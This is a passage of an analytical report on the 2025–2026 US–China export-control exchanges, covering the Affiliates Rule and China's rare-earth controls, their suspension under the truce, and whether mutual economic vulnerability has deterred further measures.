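After the presidents met on 30 October, Bessent said the United States was suspending the Affiliates Rule for a year "in return for" China's suspension of its rare-earth regime. MOFCOM described the same exchange, according to Kharon. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) sets out the wider deal, which also paused the American port fees and cut US tariffs on China by 10 percentage points. China agreed to buy soybeans, act against the chemicals used to make fentanyl, and end its investigations of American chip companies.

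### Controls as bargaining chips

CSIS argues that these exchanges changed the purpose of export controls. It says the United States used to adjust a control only when the adversary's behaviour, the technology or the threat changed, and never treated one as a bargaining chip. In 2025 both governments imposed controls to have something to trade. CSIS thinks this practice has damaged Washington's credibility, because an ally asked to join a control now has to wonder whether the United States will trade it away to Beijing a few months later.

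In May 2018 Trump publicly connected relief for ZTE with the trade deal he was negotiating with China, so controls and trade bargaining were less separate in the earlier period than CSIS suggests. But the ZTE case concerned one company's penalty for breaking the law, while the Affiliates Rule was a general national security rule, and Bessent named what the United States received for suspending it.

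The trade lawyer Michael Huneke thought the exchange would make officials value the Affiliates Rule more. In Morgan Lewis' *Bessent Floats “Unprecedented” Affiliates Rule Suspension* (2025), he said the administration had come to see it as a "counterweight" to China's mineral controls and was therefore keeping it on the books. In a letter published by Senator Wyden's office (2025), critics in Congress complained that Trump had received "very little" in return, chiefly a temporary truce in a trade war he had started.

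A control used in this way can speed up substitution even if it lasts only a few weeks. CSIS reports that when the United States cut off chip-design software in May, Beijing moved funding to Chinese software companies, and that its sense of urgency outlasted the restriction. CSIS gives no figures for the change, and China already wanted its own software. But the mechanism is plausible, because even after the United States restored the supply in July, Chinese customers remembered how suddenly it had stopped.

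Former officials feared that suspending the Affiliates Rule would also make it easier to evade. Nazak Nikakhtar, who worked at the Commerce Department in Trump's first term, told Reuters that Chinese companies could use the one-year suspension to rearrange their shareholdings. Some would need to change very little, as the ownership example shows. Dan Fisher-Owens, a trade lawyer, thought American suppliers might remain wary because the rule could return.

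### The same rules with a different commodity

*Hall of Mirrors*, from the Brussels think tank the Egmont Institute, describes the US and China as each building a permanent system of controls that reflects the other's. It argues that in October China copied the American chip regime "almost to the letter" and changed only the commodity. Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) likewise identifies the first Chinese versions of three American rules.

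| Legal form | In US export controls | In China's October package |
|---|---|---|
| Control of foreign goods made with domestic technology | Since 1959 | 66 years later |
| Control of foreign goods above a share of domestic content | 25% threshold from 1987, lower for some goods | 38 years later, at 0.1% |
| Automatic control of companies 50% owned by listed ones | 29 September 2025 | 10 days later |

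The first two forms had been available to copy for decades. China adopted them once it had the legal powers and a material other countries could not do without. The ownership rule looks more like a direct reply, although Chinese officials could have read about the coming US version in July.

Copying a rival's rule lets a government call its own measure reciprocal, but similarly worded rules can have very different effects. Cui counts 1,103 mainland Chinese entities on the American Entity List in October 2025 and 82 foreign ones on China's equivalent, so China's ownership clause could cover far fewer companies. China's rare-earth rule, however, applied to buyers everywhere. Rush Doshi of the Council on Foreign Relations argued, in Cui's summary, that the American equivalent would be requiring a licence for every chip made with US technology, wherever it was sold. Whether the October measures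 counted as escalation depends on which comparison one makes, and each government chose the one that suited it.

### Provocation, plan or leverage

The official statements fit the spiral model, in which each side mistakes the other's precautions for aggression. Washington said the Affiliates Rule closed a loophole, but Beijing saw it as an attack on the truce. Beijing described its package as a routine improvement to its export controls, but Greer called it a "global supply-chain power grab". There are other explanations for the exchange, however.

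One explanation is that China was carrying out an old plan. A senior US official told the Financial Times that the Affiliates Rule was a "total pretext", because Beijing could not have produced such an elaborate policy in two weeks, according to The Irish Times' *Scott Bessent slams China* (2025). China's national holiday, from 1 to 8 October, left only one ordinary working day between the two announcements. Cui accepts that the preparation was long, and traces it to an October 2019 Communist Party decision calling for Chinese laws that apply abroad.

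Some of the package also served other purposes. Analysts quoted in ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Export Controls* linked the technology controls to foreign companies' attempts to hire Chinese rare-earth specialists at high salaries. Egmont suggests that Beijing wanted to stop manufacturers from moving production abroad. If those had been the main aims, China would have had good reason to keep the technology controls, but it suspended them with everything else. It could do so partly because its older bans on exporting several rare-earth technologies remained in place.

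Advance preparation also does little to explain why a government publishes a rule on a particular day. The Affiliates Rule, too, had been in preparation for months. Its Bureau of Industry and Security docket number begins with 250509, which suggests that officials opened the file on 9 May 2025, the day before the Geneva talks. The bureau's later notice extending the suspension appeared in early November 2026 with a number beginning 261027, which supports reading the digits as a date. Both governments therefore had drafts ready and had to decide when to issue them.

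Bessent offered different evidence that China had meant to act "all along". He said that in August China's trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, had threatened to "unleash chaos on the global system" if the United States went ahead with port fees. MOFCOM said Bessent had seriously distorted the facts. Even if he quoted Li correctly, the threat was conditional, which suggests that China planned to retaliate if Washington acted rather than to act regardless.

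Another explanation is that China wanted leverage before the presidents met. People familiar with Chinese decision-making told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Pekingnology, that the package was "a calculated power play". The Journal also reported that China's chief negotiator had asked in Madrid for all tariffs and export controls to be removed. *As the trade war resumes* (Lipsky, 2025) adds that the US Supreme Court was about to hear a challenge to Trump's tariff powers, which might have encouraged Beijing to push harder. Greer accepted that leverage "may be one element".

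The start dates and the difficulty of running the system both support this explanation. Greer argued that MOFCOM had lacked the staff even for the April licences and could not possibly handle the much larger October regime. A rule that is hard to administer may be worth more as a concession. Pekingnology's editor doubts the Journal's account, partly because MOFCOM's public explanation mentions none of the reported demands, but this objection is weak because governments rarely publish their bargaining aims. The result is more informative. China recovered roughly what it had lost since Madrid and gained a modest tariff cut, but the main chip controls stayed, so if it was seeking the removal of everything, it settled for very little.

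Washington may also have misjudged how Beijing would see its rule. On the day of its release, US officials said it was unlikely to affect trade flows much, according to TTNews' *US Tightens Export Controls on Chinese Subsidiaries*. Chinese analysts told The New York Times that the rule had surprised Beijing, which thought it had a truce (*With Tariff Threat and Trade Controls*). After 9 October, Trump also called China's move "surprising".

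The two governments disagreed about what the truce covered. Greer called the supposed agreement on export controls "non-existent" and held up the published Geneva text, according to a rough transcript in Buyside Digest's *Bessent Floats Longer Tariff Truce for China Rare Earth Delay*. That text, as Cui also describes it, covered tariffs and China's countermeasures but contained no promise about American controls. But Bessent had said in Madrid that China received promises about future steps, and CSIS thinks the London settlement contained an implicit promise. So Beijing had reason to expect restraint even if Washington had never promised it in writing.

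American officials disagreed on whether they had been warned of China's reply. Greer told Fox News that China had given no notice, and according to the South China Morning Post he said the move was not telegraphed. Three days later, standing beside him, Bessent said it "was well flagged". MOFCOM insisted it had told the United States in advance through an export control dialogue. Cui suggests both governments may be right, if the American officials who received the message did not pass it on.

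Chairman Rabbit, a Chinese blogger quoted by Pekingnology, thinks something similar happened with the Affiliates Rule. The blogger believes officials pushed the rule through ordinary channels while Trump paid little attention, but admits to having no direct evidence. The early docket date and Trump's surprise both fit this account, though he might also have claimed to be surprised if he had approved a plan to bargain hard.

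The most likely account combines these explanations. China had prepared the package and wanted leverage, but the Affiliates Rule probably determined when it acted. Four days before the rule, Beijing had responded to the latest American listings by adding six names to its own lists. That limited response suggests it had not yet decided to impose rare earth controls on the whole world, although it might have been saving the package for the weeks before the summit.

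### Breadth, timing or content

MOFCOM objected to the breadth, timing and content of the American measures. The Affiliates Rule reached thousands of companies. MOFCOM counted 20 measures in just over 20 days after the Madrid talks, and some of the measures it objected to, including port fees, had nothing to do with technology.

The breadth of a US control seems to explain the size of China's reply better than it explains whether China replied at all. In September 2025, China answered a US listing of 23 companies with two investigations, and it answered the Affiliates Rule with a worldwide licensing regime. Yet it made no quick reply of that kind to the sweeping US chip rules of October 2022. China had fewer legal tools then, so the difference between 2022 and 2025 reflects its growing capacity to respond as much as what angered it.

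The Huawei guidance of May 2025 is the best evidence that the timing of an announcement matters. It was narrow and changed no regulation, but it came a day after a truce and helped bring on a new round of restrictions. If CSIS is right that China responded by stopping rare-earth shipments, a small step at the wrong moment did more damage than many larger ones had done before. The evidence is much weaker if the shipments were only waiting for licenses.

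The content of a measure mostly affected the form of the reply. China answered a tariff with an equal tariff, port fees with port fees, chip listings with chip investigations and an ownership rule with an ownership rule. The large exception was its rare-earth controls, which it used against tariffs in April and against a blacklist rule, the Affiliates Rule, in October, because they were the measure most likely to make Washington reconsider. The Affiliates Rule was very broad, easy to copy and issued ten days after a friendly call between the presidents. Any of these could have affected the reply, so the October exchange does not show whether a narrower rule, or the same rule issued at a quieter time, would have provoked a smaller one.

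## The truce since November 2025: have the two threats deterred?

Both governments suspended their new rules in November 2025 but did not repeal them. If the suspensions expire, the Affiliates Rule will again restrict companies half-owned by blacklisted ones, and China's October package will require licences for many foreign-made magnets for the first time. Both rules therefore remain threats, and the truce offers some evidence on whether such threats deter.

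### What each side suspended

The first suspensions lasted a year. On 23 September 2026, as Xi Jinping arrived in Washington for a state visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two governments would extend the truce by two months, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). They published most of the formal notices on 9 November. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's notice, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), leaves the Affiliates Rule suspended but does not repeal it, and the bureau plans to consider public comments on the rule in future rulemaking. On 24 November China also extended its separate pause on mineral curbs. These dates had not changed by early December.

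Most of the Chinese entries in the table come from AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026).

| Suspended measure | Suspended until | What still applies |
|---|---|---|
| US Affiliates Rule | 10 January 2027 | Restrictions on companies the US has listed by name |
| China's six export control notices of October 2025 | 10 January 2027 | Licensing of seven other rare earths since April 2025 |
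| China's near-ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the US | 27 January 2027 | Ban on dual-use exports to the US military |
| China's export ban on 16 American entities | 10 January 2027 | Exporters must still apply for licences |
| China's measures against 11 American companies on its unreliable entity list | 10 January 2027 | Chinese companies must still apply to deal with them |
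| China's additional 24% tariff on American goods | 10 January 2027 | A 10% tariff |
| China's port fees on American-linked ships | 10 January 2027 | – |

### Two months instead of a year

The renewal's shorter length does not show that Beijing had become more hostile, because Washington gave its own rule the same two months. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) calls the renewal "a reminder of who holds the switch", which suggests a threat. Bessent said the two sides were exploring "a bigger deal". MOFCOM said the extra time would let both governments review how they had carried out the existing deal, according to *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026).

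Bessent also complained that China, though buying the soybeans it had promised, was falling short on other farm goods. A short renewal lets each government check what the other has delivered before extending the truce again, much as Washington did with ZTE's temporary licence.

The difference is large for companies. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that during the suspension, a Chinese exporter may apply to supply the 16 American entities on China's export control list. But MOFCOM normally has 45 working days to decide, so an exporter that applied on 10 November, the first day of the renewal, could still be waiting when the suspension ended.

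Short renewals also limit stockpiling. A buyer purchasing at 1.7 times the normal rate builds up more than eight months of extra supply in a year, but only about six weeks' worth in two months. But American gallium buyers have already had a full year to stockpile, so the mineral threat has probably weakened somewhat, at least for those that could get licences.

Frequent deadlines bring another risk. A suspension ends unless officials renew it, so each deadline creates another chance for a quarrel between the two governments to prevent renewal. If each renewal had a 5 percent chance of failing, an annual renewal would fail in 5 percent of years, while at least one of six two-month renewals would fail in about 26 percent of years. The 5 percent is an invented figure, and frequent meetings might lower it.

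US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer expects to finish an investigation of Chinese manufacturing overcapacity by the end of the year, shortly before the January deadline. The investigation could lead to tariffs under Section 301, a US law on unfair trade practices. China's tariff commission has said it may adjust its own tariffs in response. People familiar with the American plan said the new tariffs would not push overall rates above those already agreed, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). Trump and Xi also expect to meet in December at a summit of the G20 group of large economies in Florida.

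### Looking for acts not taken

Deterrence is hard to prove because a government that does nothing may fear retaliation or may never have meant to act. The best evidence would be a measure that officials had prepared and then dropped, and testimony that they dropped it because they feared retaliation, but no case from the truce meets that standard.

The closest thing to evidence of deterrence is an American decision to drop planned sanctions. *Chips & tokens at the fault lines* (Natalucci and Rebucci, 2026), a policy paper, reports that soon after the truce Washington abandoned plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security for its role in Salt Typhoon, a 2024 series of cyberattacks on major American telecoms companies. But the paper mentions the decision only in passing and treats it as a sign of better relations. Officials may have wanted to protect the trade deal as a whole, including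 soybean sales, rather than the supply of rare earths.

The United States has also been slow to ban imports of new Chinese optical transceivers, which data centres use to move data. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, was seeking a ban by August 2026. In November the administration still planned to press ahead, according to people briefed on the matter who spoke to Reuters (AsiaOne, *Trump's China data centre curb advances despite Amazon, Google, Meta lobbying*, 2026). The opponents named in that report were American technology companies, so the delay is poor evidence that Beijing deterred Washington.

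Natalucci and Rebucci count the American offer of Nvidia's H200 chip as another sign of better relations, but the offer loosened an existing control rather than holding back a new one. According to 정 (2026), in *미·중 정상회담서 '반도체 규제 완화' 빠질 듯⋯AI는 논의*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in September that Trump had extended a hand but China had not bought the chips.

The clearest case of Chinese restraint is the mineral curbs. They would have returned by default on 28 November 2026, days after a major new American chip rule, but MOFCOM renewed their suspension. The sourcing is excellent because MOFCOM announced the renewal itself, but it did not give a reason.

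### What went ahead

The truce did not stop either government from adding restrictions. The table lists the main American steps of 2026 and China's answers.

| Date in 2026 | American step | Chinese answer |
|---|---|---|
| By 4 June | Commerce Department closes "regulatory loopholes" in chip rules | Verbal protest |
| About 8 June | Pentagon adds leading Chinese technology companies to its list of military-linked firms | Export ban on ten American entities, 46 barred from government purchasing, on 22 June |
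| By early August | FCC limits on Chinese drones and routers; more than 40 companies added to a forced-labour blacklist | Wide package of countermeasures on 5 August |
| By 20 October | Order to federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI | Verbal protest |
| 16 November | Licensing of chips for data centres that serve Chinese companies | Threat of countermeasures on 17 November; mineral pause renewed a week later |

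China's June reply looked alarming because it named MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, the companies on which Washington had spent the most to reduce its dependence on Chinese rare earths. FDD said the pause in the minerals conflict was over. *US-China rare earth clash 2.0* (Seth, 2026) quotes Wendy Cutler of the Asia Society Policy Institute as saying the move showed "how fragile the bilateral truce is". But both companies had already moved away from direct Chinese supplies. China also left its October 2025 rules suspended, and three months later the two governments agreed to extend the truce.

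MOFCOM's formal announcement cited national security and non-proliferation. Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026) reports that a spokesperson linked the ban to the Pentagon's list in a separate statement. That made the signal clearer than that of the October 2025 package, which Beijing had presented as a routine improvement. Washington could see which action had prompted the ban and roughly how large a response to expect if it took similar action again.

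The August package was broader. China barred dealings with seven American companies and organisations, six of them over their part in US sanctions related to Xinjiang. It tightened reviews of drone exports to the United States and stopped Chinese firms from cooperating with American certification bodies. It also opened a national security investigation of imported printers and copiers that run foreign software. CNBC reported these measures in *Beijing launches its broadest trade retaliation since Busan truce* (2026). MOFCOM complained that Washington had expanded the forced-labour blacklist a day after the two countries' trade negotiators met.

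The consultancy Eurasia Group noted that Beijing had kept the August measures reversible. Peter Alexander, who runs a Shanghai consultancy, thought both governments were creating new restrictions to trade away at the September summit. If he is right, the truce encouraged some measures that might look like failures of deterrence, because a government that expects to bargain wants something to give up.

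During the truce, both governments used blacklists, purchasing bans and import limits, but neither ended the suspension of its largest rules. Nuclear strategists call a similar pattern the stability–instability paradox. When two countries can each do the other unbearable harm, the fear of all-out conflict may make smaller fights feel safer.

The type of American restriction also gives some support to deterrence. Most of the steps in the table limit what Chinese companies can sell to Americans, not what they can buy from them. William Bratton, an analyst at the bank BNP Paribas, made the same observation about the measures that preceded the August package. If Washington feared losing access to rare earths over a new export control, it had good reason to turn to import limits instead. But import limits also please American competitors of Chinese companies and do not reduce American exporters'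 sales, so the shift could have happened without that fear. The November rule was also a large exception to this pattern.

### The rule on remote access to chips

Until November 2026, American controls barred Nvidia's best chips from China but did not stop Chinese companies from renting the same chips in other countries, such as Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security had advised in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. China had come to rely on such rentals. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 percent.

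The new rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the exporter knows the centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo, or to companies whose ultimate parent is based there. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of chip power, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An H200 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H200s, a small cluster by current standards.

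The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, where Washington sees a high risk of diversion to China, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

In August, Eurasia Group warned that restricting Chinese companies' access to chips through cloud services would put the truce at risk. Washington issued the rule anyway, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. US officials were already preparing for a Chinese response, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). They had evidently considered the risk of retaliation and accepted it, so China's threat did not prevent this control.

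It might have delayed the rule. Wiley calls the rule "long-awaited", but a dispute inside the administration is a simpler explanation for the wait. CNN's *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports that Bessent had challenged Lutnick in the White House Situation Room earlier in November. The Commerce Department's announcement of the rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. It is odd for a department to credit others with writing its own regulation, which suggests that Lutnick's officials had not been eager to issue it.

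The timing also followed the Republicans' loss in the midterm elections, which gave momentum to officials and legislators who wanted tighter controls.

The day after the rule came out, MOFCOM promised countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). MOFCOM did not specify any. A week later it renewed the mineral pause, although Beijing could have retaliated without a new announcement by letting it lapse.

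Fear of what Washington might do next could explain this restraint, but so could several other things. Xi is preparing for a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027 and has reason to want calm abroad. Trump had just helped bring back Huang, a strong supporter of chip sales to China, which may have persuaded Beijing that it could still deal with him directly. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a MOFCOM institute, said China was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted, and added, "We do have many options." Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce but retained a "re-escalation switch".

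It is also too early to conclude that China will not retaliate against the November rule. Companies have 60 days from the rule's publication to comment, and some have 90 days to comply. If the rule were published soon after its release, those deadlines would fall in mid-January and mid-February. Beijing could therefore wait to see how strictly Washington applied the rule before deciding whether to renew its own suspensions again. After the October 2022 chip rules, it waited seven months before acting against Micron.

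### The case for mutual vulnerability

Natalucci and Rebucci argue that the two countries have reached an economic version of mutually assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each nuclear power could devastate the other even after being attacked. The weaker side must be able to make an attack do the attacker more harm than good, but the two countries' threats over chips and rare earths do not have to be equal.

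They compare this theory of mutual vulnerability with one in which only the United States can coerce the other. If that were true, Washington would escalate while Beijing gave way or retaliated symbolically, and company executives would talk only about American restrictions. Under mutual vulnerability, both governments would escalate and then stand down without dismantling their controls, and executives would worry about Chinese restrictions too.

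The events of 2025 fit the second picture. Natalucci and Rebucci also searched companies' reports to investors for mentions of export restrictions. American technology controls dominated these mentions from 2019 to late 2024, but by the end of 2025 the gap between them and China's rare-earth controls had shrunk to less than ten percentage points.

This evidence shows that China can hurt American companies, which is a condition for deterrence, but not that fear of being hurt restrained Washington. Governments that had built up bargaining chips and traded some of them might also suspend their rules while leaving them intact. Events since their paper appeared in August test the theory better because they could not have shaped it, and the results so far are mixed. China's package that month was a substantial reply. But Washington escalated in November, and by early December Beijing had answered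 only with words, which looks more like what the theory they reject would predict.

A simple calculation shows why mutual vulnerability could stop large measures but not small ones. Suppose a measure is worth *g* to the government considering it, the chance that it triggers the rival's suspended rules is *r*, and the loss from those rules would be *L*. The government holds back if

rL > g.

Suppose *L* is 100. If a measure is worth 20 and has a 50 percent chance of triggering the rules, the expected loss is 50, so the government shelves it. If an addition to a blacklist is worth only 10 but has a 5 percent chance of triggering them, the expected loss is 5, so the government goes ahead. American officials may have judged that the remote-access rule was valuable enough, or a full Chinese reply unlikely enough, to justify going ahead.

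Christensen argues that restraint in East Asia comes from shared production that a war would destroy, whereas Natalucci and Rebucci attribute restraint to threats. The difference matters for policy because each new control may strengthen the threats while destroying some of the shared production. But Christensen also suggests that countries could deter Chinese economic coercion by diversifying their suppliers and preparing to retaliate together.

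*China is Armed for an Age of Protracted Economic Warfare* (Kumar, 2026) compares China's economic controls with its military build-up. In Kumar's account, China could deter American military pressure near its coast by about 2010 but remained exposed to economic pressure for much longer. In 2024, for example, Chinese banks stopped dealing with Russian counterparts because they feared American sanctions, which disrupted trade payments between the two countries for almost a year. China intended its newer laws and controls to close this gap.

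However, Kumar does not think the laws are purely defensive, because China also wants to deny other countries certain capabilities. China also keeps threats in reserve outside the truce. Its market regulator reopened an old Nvidia merger case in December 2024, a week after new American chip controls, and announced a preliminary finding against the company just before trade talks in September 2025. A year later Kumar described the case as still open and "held in deliberate abeyance as a bargaining chip", even though the White House had said in November 2025 that China would end its investigations of American chip companies.

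### Restraint while both sides try to escape

Each government has reason for restraint only while it is vulnerable to the other, and both are using the truce to become less vulnerable. Washington is paying for mines and magnet factories, and Beijing is limiting purchases of American chips. Natalucci and Rebucci accept that the balance of mutual vulnerability could break down if either country succeeds. They cite estimates that the United States is at least five years from meaningful independence in rare-earth processing, and that China is five to ten years from making its own chip-design software or the most advanced lithography machines.

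Suppose substitution reduces *L* in the calculation above by 20 percent a year. The expected cost of the measure worth 20 falls from 50 to about 20.5 after four years and about 16 after five. The government that shelved the measure would then go ahead, even though its rival was as willing to retaliate as before.

China can try to slow this process by supplying some countries and not others. Kumar argues that steady pressure gives importers a reason to keep cooperating and pay for alternatives, while relief for a few tempts those few to drop out. Consistent with this argument, in 2026 China kept its broadest controls on the United States suspended while cutting off Japan's supply of dysprosium. On this reading, the suspension helps preserve American dependence, and Beijing would have reason to offer it even if it did not fear the Affiliates Rule at all.

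The truce could also become less safe as the two countries get closer to ending their dependence on each other, because a government that expects to lose its leverage soon has a reason to use it while it still works. If the estimates are right, China's hold over rare earths may weaken before America's hold over chips does, and Beijing would then have that reason first.
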